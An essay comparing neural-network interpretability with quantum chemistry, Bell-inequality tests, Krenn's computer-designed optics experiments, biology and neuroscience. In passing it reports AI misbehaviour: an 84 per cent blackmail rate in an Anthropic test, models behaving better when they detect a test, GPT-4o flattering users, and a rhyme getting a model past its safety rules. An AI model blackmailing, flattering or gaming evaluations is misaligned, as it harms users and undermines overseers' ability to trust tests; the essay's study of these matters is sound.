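Even a molecule as small as benzene, which has 42 electrons, has a quantum state too large to write down in full. To describe one electron roughly, a chemist might divide the space around the molecule into a grid with ten steps in each direction and record an amplitude for each of the 1,000 cells. But describing all 42 electrons together requires an amplitude for every possible arrangement of them among the cells. That takes 1,000⁴², or 10¹²⁶, numbers, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

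This is much closer to the situation of people who study neural networks. They know the lowest-level rules completely, as Hill and Gyges both insist, but the behaviour they care about is still hard to explain. Another reader of The Algorithmic Bridge made almost the same point, saying that every calculation in a network is visible but people lack a reduction to something they can grasp, like the laws for the large-scale behaviour of trillions of particles. The reader feared that no such reduction exists.

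Dirac followed this complaint with a call for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation, and chemists and physicists spent the rest of the century developing them. Walter Heitler and Fritz London had already made a rough calculation for the hydrogen molecule in 1927. It gave only about two-thirds of the measured binding energy, but it showed why two neutral atoms stick together. By 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz had computed this energy very precisely, and their result differed from the best measurement by about one part in ten thousand. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg measured it again and found that the calculation had been more accurate than the earlier measurement.

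Some of these methods also gave people ideas they could use without a computer. In 1931 Erich Hückel simplified the problem of ring-shaped molecules drastically, by ignoring most of the electrons and nearly all the forces between the rest. In a ring of N carbon atoms, the remaining electrons can then have only these energies:

E = a + 2b cos(2πk/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here a is the energy of an electron on a single atom and b, a negative number, is the effect of having a neighbour. Each energy level holds two electrons. Benzene has six such electrons, and filling the lowest levels gives a total of 6a + 8b. Three separate double bonds would give 6a + 6b, so the ring is more stable by 2b. For a ring of four carbon atoms, both sums come to 4a + 4b, so the ring is no more stable than separate double bonds. Chemists did find the four-atom ring extremely hard to make. Hückel also predicted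 that a ring of seven would be stable if it lost an electron, which chemists confirmed in 1954. His model is an effective theory, which predicts large-scale behaviour without tracking every component.

Bounds on a network's accuracy resemble bounds that quantum chemists use. A chemist can guess a state for a molecule, calculate its average energy and be certain that the true lowest energy is no higher. The proofs by Gross and colleagues similarly guarantee that a network's accuracy is no lower than some figure. Other methods in quantum chemistry give no such guarantee. The most widely used one, which earned Walter Kohn a share of the Nobel Prize in 1998, replaces benzene's 10¹²⁶ amplitudes with the density of electrons in each of the 1,000 cells. Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the density is enough in principle to fix the lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists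 use approximations that they have tested on many molecules.

The comparison with chemistry still fails in two ways. First, one equation covers every molecule, and a chemist only has to fill in the nuclei and the number of electrons, so a method that works for benzene has a good chance of working for its relatives. Each neural network has its own weights, and a circuit that researchers have explained in Llama may not exist in another model. Second, chemists couldn't run the exact calculation, but they already had bonds, valence and benzene's ring from nineteenth-century laboratory work. Researchers can run Llama in seconds but have too few concepts of this kind to explain it.

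Those nineteenth-century ideas had roots in alchemy, a disreputable practice that nonetheless left chemists with useful techniques and substances. A 2021 column in Quanta Magazine recalls the AI researcher Ali Rahimi's complaint that neural networks resemble alchemy, a collection of tricks combined with a good deal of optimism, and asks whether that would be so bad. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more confident, predicting a mathematical science called learning mechanics that would make the unstated assumptions of interpretability researchers explicit and explain how mechanisms develop during training. Interpretability would in turn supply phenomena for learning mechanics to explain, somewhat as chemists gave Hückel benzene to explain.

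Physicists can also have the right equation for decades before they can explain a phenomenon. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, have been known since 1911. Physicists had the right equation for the electrons in these materials in the 1920s but couldn't explain superconductivity until 1957. In 1986 researchers discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. There is still no generally accepted explanation for these, although nobody thinks the equation is wrong.

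### Confusion as a fact about the observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now thinks that neural networks are dangerously opaque, argued in 2008 that quantum mechanics isn't mysterious. In *Quantum Explanations* he wrote that the theory is counterintuitive, but that this is "a problem with your intuitions, not a problem with quantum mechanics". Nature behaved this way for billions of years before anyone was surprised by it. He blamed the confusion partly on teachers who follow the order of history, so that students first learn about waves and particles, then hear that light is both, and are already bewildered when they reach the actual rules. He preferred to start with amplitudes and half-silvered mirrors, so that students don't expect a photon to be a little ball and see no paradox when it never reaches one of the detectors.

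Cammarata makes a similar remark about polysemantic neurons in a passage that thezvi quotes. He writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. His remedy also resembles Yudkowsky's. When he is stuck, he asks how he would describe the neuron to someone without using groups of nouns, which rules out "cats and cars" but allows "V-shaped".

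Both are right that confusion belongs to the person who is confused but, as with 1a3orn's astronomer, that alone gives no reason to expect an answer. Their argument also requires that better concepts exist and that people can find them. Cammarata's list of causes shows that this varies from case to case. Bad tools and bad explanations are the observer's fault, but he also lists networks that learned poorly and networks that really pack unrelated things into one neuron, which no change of vocabulary would make simple.

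Yudkowsky's better concept was the many-worlds interpretation, which he regarded as clearly correct. Most physicists haven't adopted it, and he admitted in the same series of essays that he couldn't explain where the Born rule comes from. The dispute is very hard to settle by experiment, because many-worlds and most of its rivals predict the same results. Cammarata's claims are easier to test, since anybody can check whether a neuron responds as he expects.

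Yudkowsky can call quantum mechanics clear and neural networks opaque without contradicting himself. Ignorance can be dangerous even if it is a fact about the observer, and he thinks the people who build large networks are ignorant of how they work in a way that could get everyone killed.

### An experiment that a program designed

The physicist Mario Krenn, whose hopes for understandable science Schwartz rejected, has spent years trying to learn from solutions that no person thought of. His programs design experiments in quantum optics. Krenn and Champion (2026) report that the programs have found set-ups no human physicist could find, including some that produce complicated forms of entanglement, in which measurements on separate particles give linked results. Physicists have since built many of these experiments.

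An early program called Melvin, which Krenn and colleagues described in 2016, was ordinary software. It combined lasers, crystals and mirrors more or less at random, simulated the result, and kept combinations that proved useful. One of its designs produced a kind of entanglement that Krenn had failed to produce himself, and he could not at first see how it worked. He and his colleagues analyzed the design and published the idea behind it in 2017 as *Entanglement by Path Identity*.

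Certain crystals occasionally turn laser light into a pair of photons. Suppose a physicist sets up four such crystals and four paths, a, b, c and d. One crystal sends its pair into a and b, another into c and d, another into a and c, and the last into b and d. She keeps only the cases in which she finds one photon in each path. This happens if either the ab and cd crystals fired or the ac and bd crystals did. Because the paths coincide exactly, nothing in the experiment records which pair of crystals fired, so the amplitudes for the two possibilities add up. If the ab and cd crystals produce photons with property 0 and the others produce photons with property 1, the four photons are entangled. When she measures them, they will all have property 0 or all have property 1, although nothing had settled which beforehand.

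Krenn and two colleagues then noticed that such experiments can be drawn as graphs, with a dot for each path and a line for each crystal. Each way of getting one photon in every path is a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once. Mathematicians had long studied such sets, and their results implied limits on what the experiments could do. Four photons can share at most three properties in these experiments, labelled 0, 1 and 2. With six or more photons the limit is two, as long as the amplitudes for different sets of lines never cancel.

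So a baffling design had led people to an idea they could draw on paper and use to rule out other designs without simulating them. In 2021 Krenn and colleagues built the graphs into a new program, which starts with many lines and removes as many as it can so that people can read what is left. Gao and colleagues later did something similar with transformers by forcing most of their weights to zero.

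Krenn and Champion go further and argue that whenever a machine answers a question humans can't, its solution "must contain new ideas and tricks" for people to learn from. The chess endings that take 500 moves to win are evidence against this, since strong players have studied them and found very little they can use. Krenn and Champion also admit that learning from computer-designed solutions can be extremely difficult. Melvin's design was an unusually good candidate for learning because it had few parts and Krenn already knew what every crystal and mirror did.

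## Quantum terms and quantum mathematics applied to neural networks

Krenn and his colleagues used graphs to understand quantum experiments, while other people have used quantum ideas to describe neural networks. Sometimes the two fields only share a word, such as "superposition". Some writers draw loose comparisons, for example between a chatbot's possible replies and parallel worlds. A few researchers apply the mathematics of quantum theory to networks, so readers can check their claims by calculation.

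### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has only two neurons with which to record whether a text mentions Monday, mentions Texas or is in French. It can still store all three in the arrangement described earlier, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

Monday = (1, 0)

Texas = (−0.5, 0.87)

French = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons. If several features are present, the network adds their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the two products. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the general form:

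x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the features present, the columns of W are their directions, x holds the activations, and f′ holds the readings. The constants b are all zero in this example, so ReLU only sets negative readings to zero.

| Features present | Activations | Readings for Monday, Texas, French | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
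| Monday and Texas | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the unwanted readings interference. When Monday is the only feature present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are present, both are read at half strength, and ReLU can't restore them. All three together cancel completely, so the network can't tell a French text about a Monday in Texas from a text with none of these features.

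The value of this arrangement depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is present in 10 per cent of texts, independently of the others, the arrangement goes wrong only in the 2.8 per cent of texts where two or more occur together. A network with one neuron for Monday, one for Texas and none for French would go wrong in 10 per cent of texts. If each feature is present in half of texts, both arrangements go wrong half the time.

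Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, they stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

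A photon that can take either of two paths also has a state made of two numbers, called amplitudes. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.8. By the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is the square of its amplitude, so a physicist with a detector on each path has a 36 per cent chance of finding the photon on the first and a 64 per cent chance on the second. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles and the squares add up to one. She gets a single click, which doesn't tell her the amplitudes.

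If two neurons have activations of 0.6 and 0.8, a researcher can read both numbers exactly and repeatedly. These activations give readings of 0.6 for Monday, 0.39 for Texas and 0 for French. The readings are strengths, not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to one, and the network can represent Monday and Texas at the same time.

This difference remains even when the geometry is identical. Physicists can prepare a photon in one of three states whose directions are 120 degrees apart, like those of the three features. If all three states are equally likely, no measurement on a single photon can identify the state correctly more than two-thirds of the time, whereas the network always identifies the active feature correctly when only one is active.

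Both fields therefore add vectors, and the sums can cancel, as the amplitudes did at detector A in the experiment with half-silvered mirrors. But the text either mentions Texas or doesn't, regardless of what the network stores, whereas on the Copenhagen view the photon has no definite path until a detector clicks.

People had long used "superposition" for the adding of ordinary waves, so network researchers didn't need to take the word from quantum mechanics. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the vector a computer learns for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and described the senses as lying in linear superposition. *Zoom In* used the word in 2020 for the car circuit that Cammarata later withdrew. Elhage and colleagues then demonstrated the effect in their small trained networks. They relate it to compressed sensing,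 a mathematical method for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero, and to theories of how groups of brain cells share information. They also compare one pattern in their results to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which an electrical property of a material stays at certain fractions, but their definition of superposition doesn't depend on the comparison.

### Branching texts and observers

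The pseudonymous writer Janus described language models as "multiverse generators" in a 2021 essay. A model gives a probability for every possible next word, so a person can create a tree of texts by trying several words and continuing from each. Janus compared this tree to the branching universe of the many-worlds interpretation, and built a writing program called Loom for exploring such trees.

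The probabilities of different branches of such a tree add in the ordinary way. If a story has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a rainy ending through a chapter at sea and a 10 per cent chance through a chapter in the mountains, its total chance of a rainy ending is 30 per cent. The two routes can't cancel as a photon's two paths can, because probabilities are never negative. A person can also return to an earlier point in the text and try another branch, which nobody can do with the universe.

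The comparison is still a useful reminder that one reply is only one sample, although a tree of coin tosses would illustrate this equally well. For instance, the 84 per cent rate of blackmail in Anthropic's test describes many possible replies and can't be determined from any one of them.

Some people also apply the phrase "observer effect" to neural networks. In the experiment with two half-silvered mirrors, all the photons reached detector B. If the physicist finds out which path each photon takes, even without absorbing it, detectors A and B will each register half of them. She also cannot copy the photon's state and examine the copy instead. In 1982 several physicists, including Dennis Dieks, who later wrote about intelligible theories, proved that no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state.

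A researcher can copy a network's activations to a file without affecting the computation. She can also change one copy of the network and compare it with an unchanged copy. In *On the Interpretability of Quantum Neural Networks*, Pira and Ferrie (2024) contrast ordinary networks with networks designed to run on quantum computers. The numbers in an ordinary network are "directly accessible", but people can reconstruct a quantum state only by preparing and measuring it many times, which is so inefficient that it defeats the purpose of using one.

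A common way to explain a neural network's answer is to fit a simple model to the network's answers near one input. Pira and Ferrie adapted this method to quantum networks, whose answers are random, by fitting many simple models and treating the whole collection as the explanation. For some inputs, a quantum network is about equally likely to give either of two labels. Pira and Ferrie argue that the only accurate explanation of the label is then that it was random, so quantum networks are opaque in a way that ordinary networks are not.

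A language model that behaves better when it detects a test is responding to clues in its input, such as an unrealistic company name, and testers can try to remove those clues. The model cannot detect that its activations are being recorded, because recording adds nothing to the input. Ordinary software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained code that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Such behaviour makes tests of both cars and chatbots less trustworthy, but it does not involve quantum mechanics.

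### Bell's theorem

John Bell showed in 1964 that physicists can test whether particles carry predetermined results for the measurements they might undergo. John Clauser and three colleagues put the test into its usual form, the CHSH inequality, in 1969.

A source sends one photon to Alice and its partner to Bob, who is far away. Alice makes one of two measurements, A or A′, and Bob makes B or B′. Every result is +1 or −1. Suppose the photons already carry the answers a, a′, b and b′. Then

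ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way round. The whole expression is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, which physicists call S, must lie between these values. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products for each pair of photons, but if they choose their measurements at random, they can estimate the average of each product separately. (Some researchers put the minus sign on another product, which makes no difference to the argument.)

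Quantum mechanics predicts that suitably entangled photons can break this limit. Each of the four averages can have a size of about 0.71, with the signs arranged so that S is 2√2 (about 2.83). Experiments have confirmed this prediction, and Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on it. No quantum system can exceed 2√2, although S could arithmetically be as high as 4.

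The argument assumes that neither person's results depend on which measurement the other chooses. If Alice and Bob could telephone each other, they could reach 4 without any photons. Alice would always answer +1, and Bob would answer −1 if they had chosen A′ and B′ and +1 otherwise. The averages would be 1, 1, 1 and −1, and subtracting the last gives 4. A value above 2 is therefore interesting only if Bob doesn't know which measurement Alice chose.

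### Horses whinny and tigers growl

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, applied the CHSH inequality to ChatGPT and Gemini, using a test they had earlier given to 81 people. Each person chose a good example of "The Animal Acts". The animals were either a horse and a bear or a tiger and a cat, and the sounds were either growling and whinnying or snorting and meowing. Combining each pair of animals with each pair of sounds gives four questions, which take the place of the four pairs of measurements in the CHSH inequality.

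The people's answers gave an S of 2.42. ChatGPT scored 2.25 over 81 repetitions when the researchers asked for imaginative answers and 3.09 when they didn't, although the probabilities they report for the second case give about 3.53. Gemini scored 2.12 and 4, respectively. In guided conversations, both models scored 4. Aerts and colleagues conclude that human and artificial language share a quantum-like organisation.

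Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, had already objected to applying the inequality to the human data in this way. People chose growling over whinnying 31 per cent of the time when the choice of animals was a horse or a bear, but 86 per cent of the time when it was a tiger or a cat. The answer to one question depends on what the other question is, just as Bob's answers do when he has a telephone. *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (2015) calls such shifts "almost a universal rule" in studies of behaviour.

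Dzhafarov and colleagues use a stricter test that allows for this. They subtract 2 from S, and also subtract the total amount by which the average answers shift from one context to another. Only a positive result shows contextuality, which means that no single set of ready-made answers can explain the data even after allowing for the shifts. For the animals they obtained

2.42 − 2 − 3.78 = −3.36

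The same calculation for ChatGPT's imaginative answers gives about −3.5. Dzhafarov and colleagues also examined 23 experiments in which people interpreted ambiguous phrases such as "apple chip" after seeing other words, and every result was negative.

Aerts and colleagues reply that the ban on signalling concerns distance in physical space, whereas they study how words combine into a whole. That is a legitimate subject, but a program with four hand-written lines could always answer that the horse whinnies, the horse snorts, the tiger growls and the cat meows. It would score 4, which, as Sienicki (2026) points out in a comment on the paper, is higher than entanglement can produce. Sienicki also notes that the questions are part of the prompt, so a model's internal state will normally depend on them. A high score thus shows that a system can match animals to their sounds, and doesn't distinguish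 a neural network from ordinary software.

### Language models as Alice and Bob

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025), in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, designed an experiment closer to a Bell test. They gave language models sentences with two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow", and told each model to answer as a character such as a surgeon or a bus driver. Two characters stood for Alice's measurements and two for Bob's. Another call to a model sorted each interpretation into one of two meanings, scored +1 or −1.

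They ran eight experiments. S was 2.8 and 1.2 in the two experiments with five trials, 2.0 and 2.44 in the two with ten, 2.32 and 2.0 in the two with twenty, 2.33 with fifty and 1.83 with two hundred. They reported no margins of error, and S stayed within the ordinary limit of 2 in the largest experiment. They cite Dzhafarov's objection and warn that direct influences of context could produce a value above 2.

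In a much larger follow-up, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in about 32,700 trials. They varied the words and the settings that control how randomly a model picks its output, and ran ten trials for each combination. S exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations (35.6 per cent) and reached 4.0 in some.

Bell's argument makes these results puzzling. The four characters in a trial were separate copies of a model with no shared state, so no copy's answer could depend on which character another was playing. If the same four answers go into all four products, as the description suggests, the algebra above keeps S between −2 and 2 whatever the answers are. If each product uses fresh answers, S can exceed 2 by chance. For example, if every character nearly always reads the sentence the same way, all four averages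 are close to 1 and S is close to 2. With ten trials, one disagreement in the product with the minus sign lowers its average to 0.8 and raises S to 2.2. The most common value for every model was near 2. Small samples or the method of calculation are therefore more likely explanations than a new kind of contextuality.

Agostino and colleagues argue from their results that researchers who look for parts with fixed meanings can never fully explain how a model interprets language, and that S may set an upper limit on how much such an explanation can cover. This wouldn't follow even if the violations were real. An ordinary computer produced every answer by arithmetic, and the activations behind each one can be recorded. The word "trunk" may well produce different activations for the surgeon and the bus driver, because the character's description is part of the model's input. An explanation of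 the model has to include the description's influence, but nothing prevents it from doing so.

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence for contextuality because their tests allow for some signalling. They studied how BERT, an older language model, matches descriptions to nouns. For example, three texts might describe a dog and a cat. In the first, a reader takes the small animal to be the hungry one. In the second, the hungry animal is the loud one. In the third, the small animal and the loud animal are different. Each text makes sense, but no single choice of which animal is small, hungry and loud fits all three.

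Lo and colleagues generated 51,966,480 cases with nouns and adjectives from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Of these, 77,118 (about 0.15 per cent) were contextual by one criterion, and 36,938,948 (about 71 per cent) were contextual by another, based on Dzhafarov's approach. So contextuality can occur in a language model's probabilities, but how often depends heavily on the definition. Contextuality here is a property of answers collected from different texts. BERT calculated each probability separately, and every number inside it had a definite value throughout.

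### Networks that keep track of a qubit

Researchers have learned more from quantum mathematics when they used it to predict what they would find inside a network. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from three artificial sources. They chose sources for which they knew the most compact way to make the best possible predictions.

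The first source is a machine with three hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and may change state. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot be sure of the current state, so the best predictor keeps a probability for each state. The three probabilities add up to one, so together they correspond to a point in a triangle.

The second source, the Bloch Walk, produces the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 as if someone were repeatedly measuring a qubit, the simplest quantum system. No machine with a finite list of hidden states can produce exactly the same statistics. But a predictor needs to remember only two numbers, x and z, which mark a point in a disc. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the probabilities of the next symbol are

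P(0) = (1 + 0.275z)/4 and P(1) = (1 − 0.275z)/4

P(2) = (1 + 0.275x)/4 and P(3) = (1 − 0.275x)/4

Both numbers start at zero, so each symbol has a probability of one quarter. After a 0, the predictor replaces z with (z + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275z) and x with −0.96x/(1 + 0.275z). Similar rules apply to the other symbols. The order of the symbols matters, as the order of quantum measurements often does. The next symbol has a 23.2 per cent chance of being 0 after 0 and then 2, but a 26.9 per cent chance after 2 and then 0.

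The third source, the Moon process, can't come from any finite quantum system either. It belongs to a wider family of theories, which Riechers and colleagues call post-quantum, that physicists invented to study what makes quantum mechanics special. The best predictor of the Moon process also needs just a few numbers, but the points they mark form a different curved shape.

The networks were trained only on the symbols, not on these descriptions. After training, Riechers and colleagues recorded the activations for many sequences. For all three sources, they found a fixed linear formula that turned the activations for each sequence into the correct point. They then compared the angles between pairs of points in the recovered shape with those in the true shape. The agreement, measured by R², was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For the second and third sources, shapes based on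 an ordinary approximation with finitely many states scored only 0.36 to 0.56. Networks with random weights also fitted badly, so the shapes came from training. Transformers and older types of network learned essentially the same shapes.

A linear formula shows that the activations contain the two numbers. By Harding's standard for representation, researchers would also have to show that the network uses them, for instance by moving the point and checking that the predictions change accordingly. The formula's fit did improve as the networks' predictions improved, which is some evidence that the networks use the numbers.

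The network is still a classical system. Anyone can follow the rules for x and z with a pocket calculator, and the network stores the two numbers in ordinary memory, where a researcher can read and copy them. The result that no finite machine can reproduce the source's statistics applies to machines that have a fixed list of states and must match those statistics exactly. A network approximates the source with decimal numbers, to the precision of its hardware.

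Such networks also can't replace quantum computers. The best predictor for a system of N qubits may have to keep track of up to 4ᴺ numbers. This is easy for one qubit, but Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating a quantum computer that could break common encryption would take a network of at least 2⁴⁰⁰¹ − 2 neurons, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

For these small networks, the quantum description makes interpretation easier. With it, the researchers knew in advance what shape to look for and could replace an infinite list of hidden states with two numbers. Someone without the theory might have had more trouble, since a sparse autoencoder might divide the disc into many separate features without showing that they belong together. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues needed trigonometry to recognise addition on a circle.

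Riechers and colleagues expect that the largest commercial models already compress information like this. That will be much harder to check. The researchers built their three sources themselves, so they could calculate the right shape for each, but nobody has a comparable description of the source of human writing.

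## Comparisons with biology, neuroscience and statistical physics

Riechers and colleagues could calculate what they would find inside their networks before they looked, which biologists can rarely do. Biologists study organisms that nobody designed, work out what the parts do one at a time, and seldom expect to end up with an equation. Many interpretability researchers therefore take biology as their model. Others look instead to neuroscience, to the study of complex systems such as the weather, or to statistical physics, which explains how huge numbers of particles behave together.

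### Dissecting an alien organism

In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, everybody would be desperate to find out how. His *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) compares people who look inside networks to the early anatomists who performed the first dissections. He notes that the same features form in many separately trained networks, much as bats and dolphins both evolved echolocation. He also compares a polysemantic neuron to a gene with several unrelated effects.

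Olah's comparison with genetics has already saved work. Geneticists who study how genes switch one another on and off look for motifs, which are small, recurring patterns of connection, and Olah finds motifs in image networks too. A network may contain many copies of the same detector, each turned to a different angle, and anyone who understands one copy understands the rest. Olah says this can make a circuit up to 50 times simpler. The geneticists' methods don't transfer easily, though, because they rely on each gene affecting only a few others. Olah advises readers to take all these analogies "with a big grain of salt".

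*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic study that traced how Claude found the capital of Texas, compares features to cells. Biologists with microscopes will agree on where a cell ends because it has a membrane, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer may find mostly different features.

Biologists say they understand a trait when they can follow its causes from the parts to the whole. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one DNA base in a gene puts the wrong amino acid into haemoglobin. The altered molecules stick together when they release their oxygen, bending red blood cells into sickles that block small blood vessels. Height has no such explanation. In 2022 geneticists reported about 12,000 places in the genome that affect it, nearly all very slightly, which together accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation among people of European descent.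 Some behaviours of a neural network, such as closing a bracket, may have causes that can be traced step by step, like those of sickle-cell disease, while others, such as judging the tone of a letter, may result from many small effects, as height does.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook want researchers to borrow the life sciences' methods of discovery as well as their vocabulary. They argue that explaining a network piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that people need to understand the whole to make it safe.

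### Closed, deterministic and built by people

Potts thinks neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He adds that biologists seem undaunted by their harder subject, so AI researchers should be as ambitious.

Those three properties help less than he suggests. Rule 30 is closed, deterministic and written by a person, but it is still hard to predict. Nobody designed a neural network's internal mechanisms. A single pass through a model is closed, but a model that browses the web isn't, because what it does next depends on what it finds there. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that such a system may well be computationally irreducible. Even if it is, people could still learn general facts about it, as they can about Rule 30.

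Potts has a better case if he means that researchers can do experiments on networks that biologists can only dream of. They can record everything that happens inside a network, repeat a run exactly, and change any part while keeping the rest fixed. (Commercial services sometimes give slightly different answers to the same request, but a researcher can remove this variation.)

Nanda described one such experiment to Wiblin. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and records the activations. She then asks about Babe Ruth, but replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the first run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carried the information about the player. By repeating this for each part of the model, she can find where the information is at every stage. Researchers call the method activation patching. Neuroscientists can't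 do this with a person, because they can't return a brain to exactly the same state.

Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, but they still can't predict everything the worm does. The diagram showed which neurons were connected, but not how strong most connections were or whether they excited or inhibited the next neuron. The weights of an artificial neural network include both, and access to them might make the network easier to understand. The difficulty of understanding the worm therefore doesn't show that artificial networks will be equally hard to understand.

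Biologists have other advantages, though. They have studied the same species of worm since the 1960s, while AI companies replace their best models every few months. Living things also share ancestors, so a discovery about yeast often holds for human cells, whereas researchers who study neural networks have to check each time whether a circuit found in one network exists in another.

Potts admits that the access hasn't yet made AI much safer. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. Potts writes that, as far as the public knows, no one traced the flattery to a circuit.

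### What an electrode and a lesion can show

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed an electrode in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* describes how they tried images for hours while the cell barely responded. Then the edge of a glass slide moved in the projector, casting a line of shadow, and the cell fired rapidly. They had found cells that respond to edges at a particular angle. Image networks learn similar edge detectors in their early layers. Olah used to think the connection between networks and brains was superficial, but changed his mind after repeatedly finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

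Recording from a neuron shows which of the stimuli tried so far make it fire. It can't rule out a response to an untested stimulus, and it doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with the signal.

Brain damage gives a different kind of evidence. In 1861 Paul Broca described a man with damage towards the front of the left side of his brain, who could say little except "tan" but understood much of what people told him. Carl Wernicke later described patients with damage further back, who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood poorly. Together, the cases show that producing and understanding speech depend on partly different regions. They don't show what either region computes, and damaging the games chip produced equally neat results that meant very little.

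A lesion can also make a part seem less important than it is. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind disabled single attention layers in a language model and found that later layers partly compensated within the same forward pass. Measuring only the change in the final answer would therefore underestimate what the disabled layer normally did.

Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how a model works. Nanda's example is an experiment in which David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have found the stored fact and rewritten it. But if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". Nanda's explanation is that the edit added a new record strong enough to override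 the old one, without deleting it. The experiment showed that the edit was enough to produce the answer, but not that the model normally stores facts that way. Programmers make the same mistake when a patch removes a symptom and they assume they have found the bug.

### Weather forecasts and parking spaces

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers shouldn't start from neurons and circuits. They regard a network as a complex system, in which huge numbers of weakly interacting parts produce patterns that can't be found in any single part. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the next, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect clearer explanations from a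 network.

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while people can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. A paragraph can't replace the model, or nobody would need the model. The Linux kernel won't fit into a paragraph either, but programmers explain it one part at a time.

Most of their case rests on the field's record:

| Method | What went wrong, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott |
|---|---|
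| Pictures of what activates a neuron | Many were abstract and strange, and many neurons responded to unrelated things |
| Saliency maps | They barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
| Sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT | The apparent theme vanished when researchers used a different set of texts |
| A circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights | It took months to find and worked less well after a slight change to the task's format |
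| Sparse autoencoders | They detected harmful requests less well than a simple baseline |

The BERT result is the most worrying, because anyone who labels neurons from a limited collection of texts could repeat the mistake. The saliency maps are weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability, since they never described a mechanism. The list also ends in May 2025, before researchers used a circuit in a sparse network to predict a bracket-counting mistake.

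Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change behaviour. For instance, researchers can find a direction for honesty, much as they would for a linear probe, then push the activations along it. In support, they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. But an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, and engineers still learn a lot from studying its engines.

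Researchers say they have used representation engineering to make models more honest and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge. But most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed only to hide the knowledge, and researchers would have to look at the details inside a model to find out whether representation engineering also only hides it.

Their argument about rare cases also counts against their own proposal. They warn that a simplified explanation leaves out edge cases, where many of the dangers lie, but a high-level pattern is also a simplified explanation. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* makes this objection to high-level theories in general. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to break its safety rules, the problem won't show up in a single number averaged over millions of parameters.

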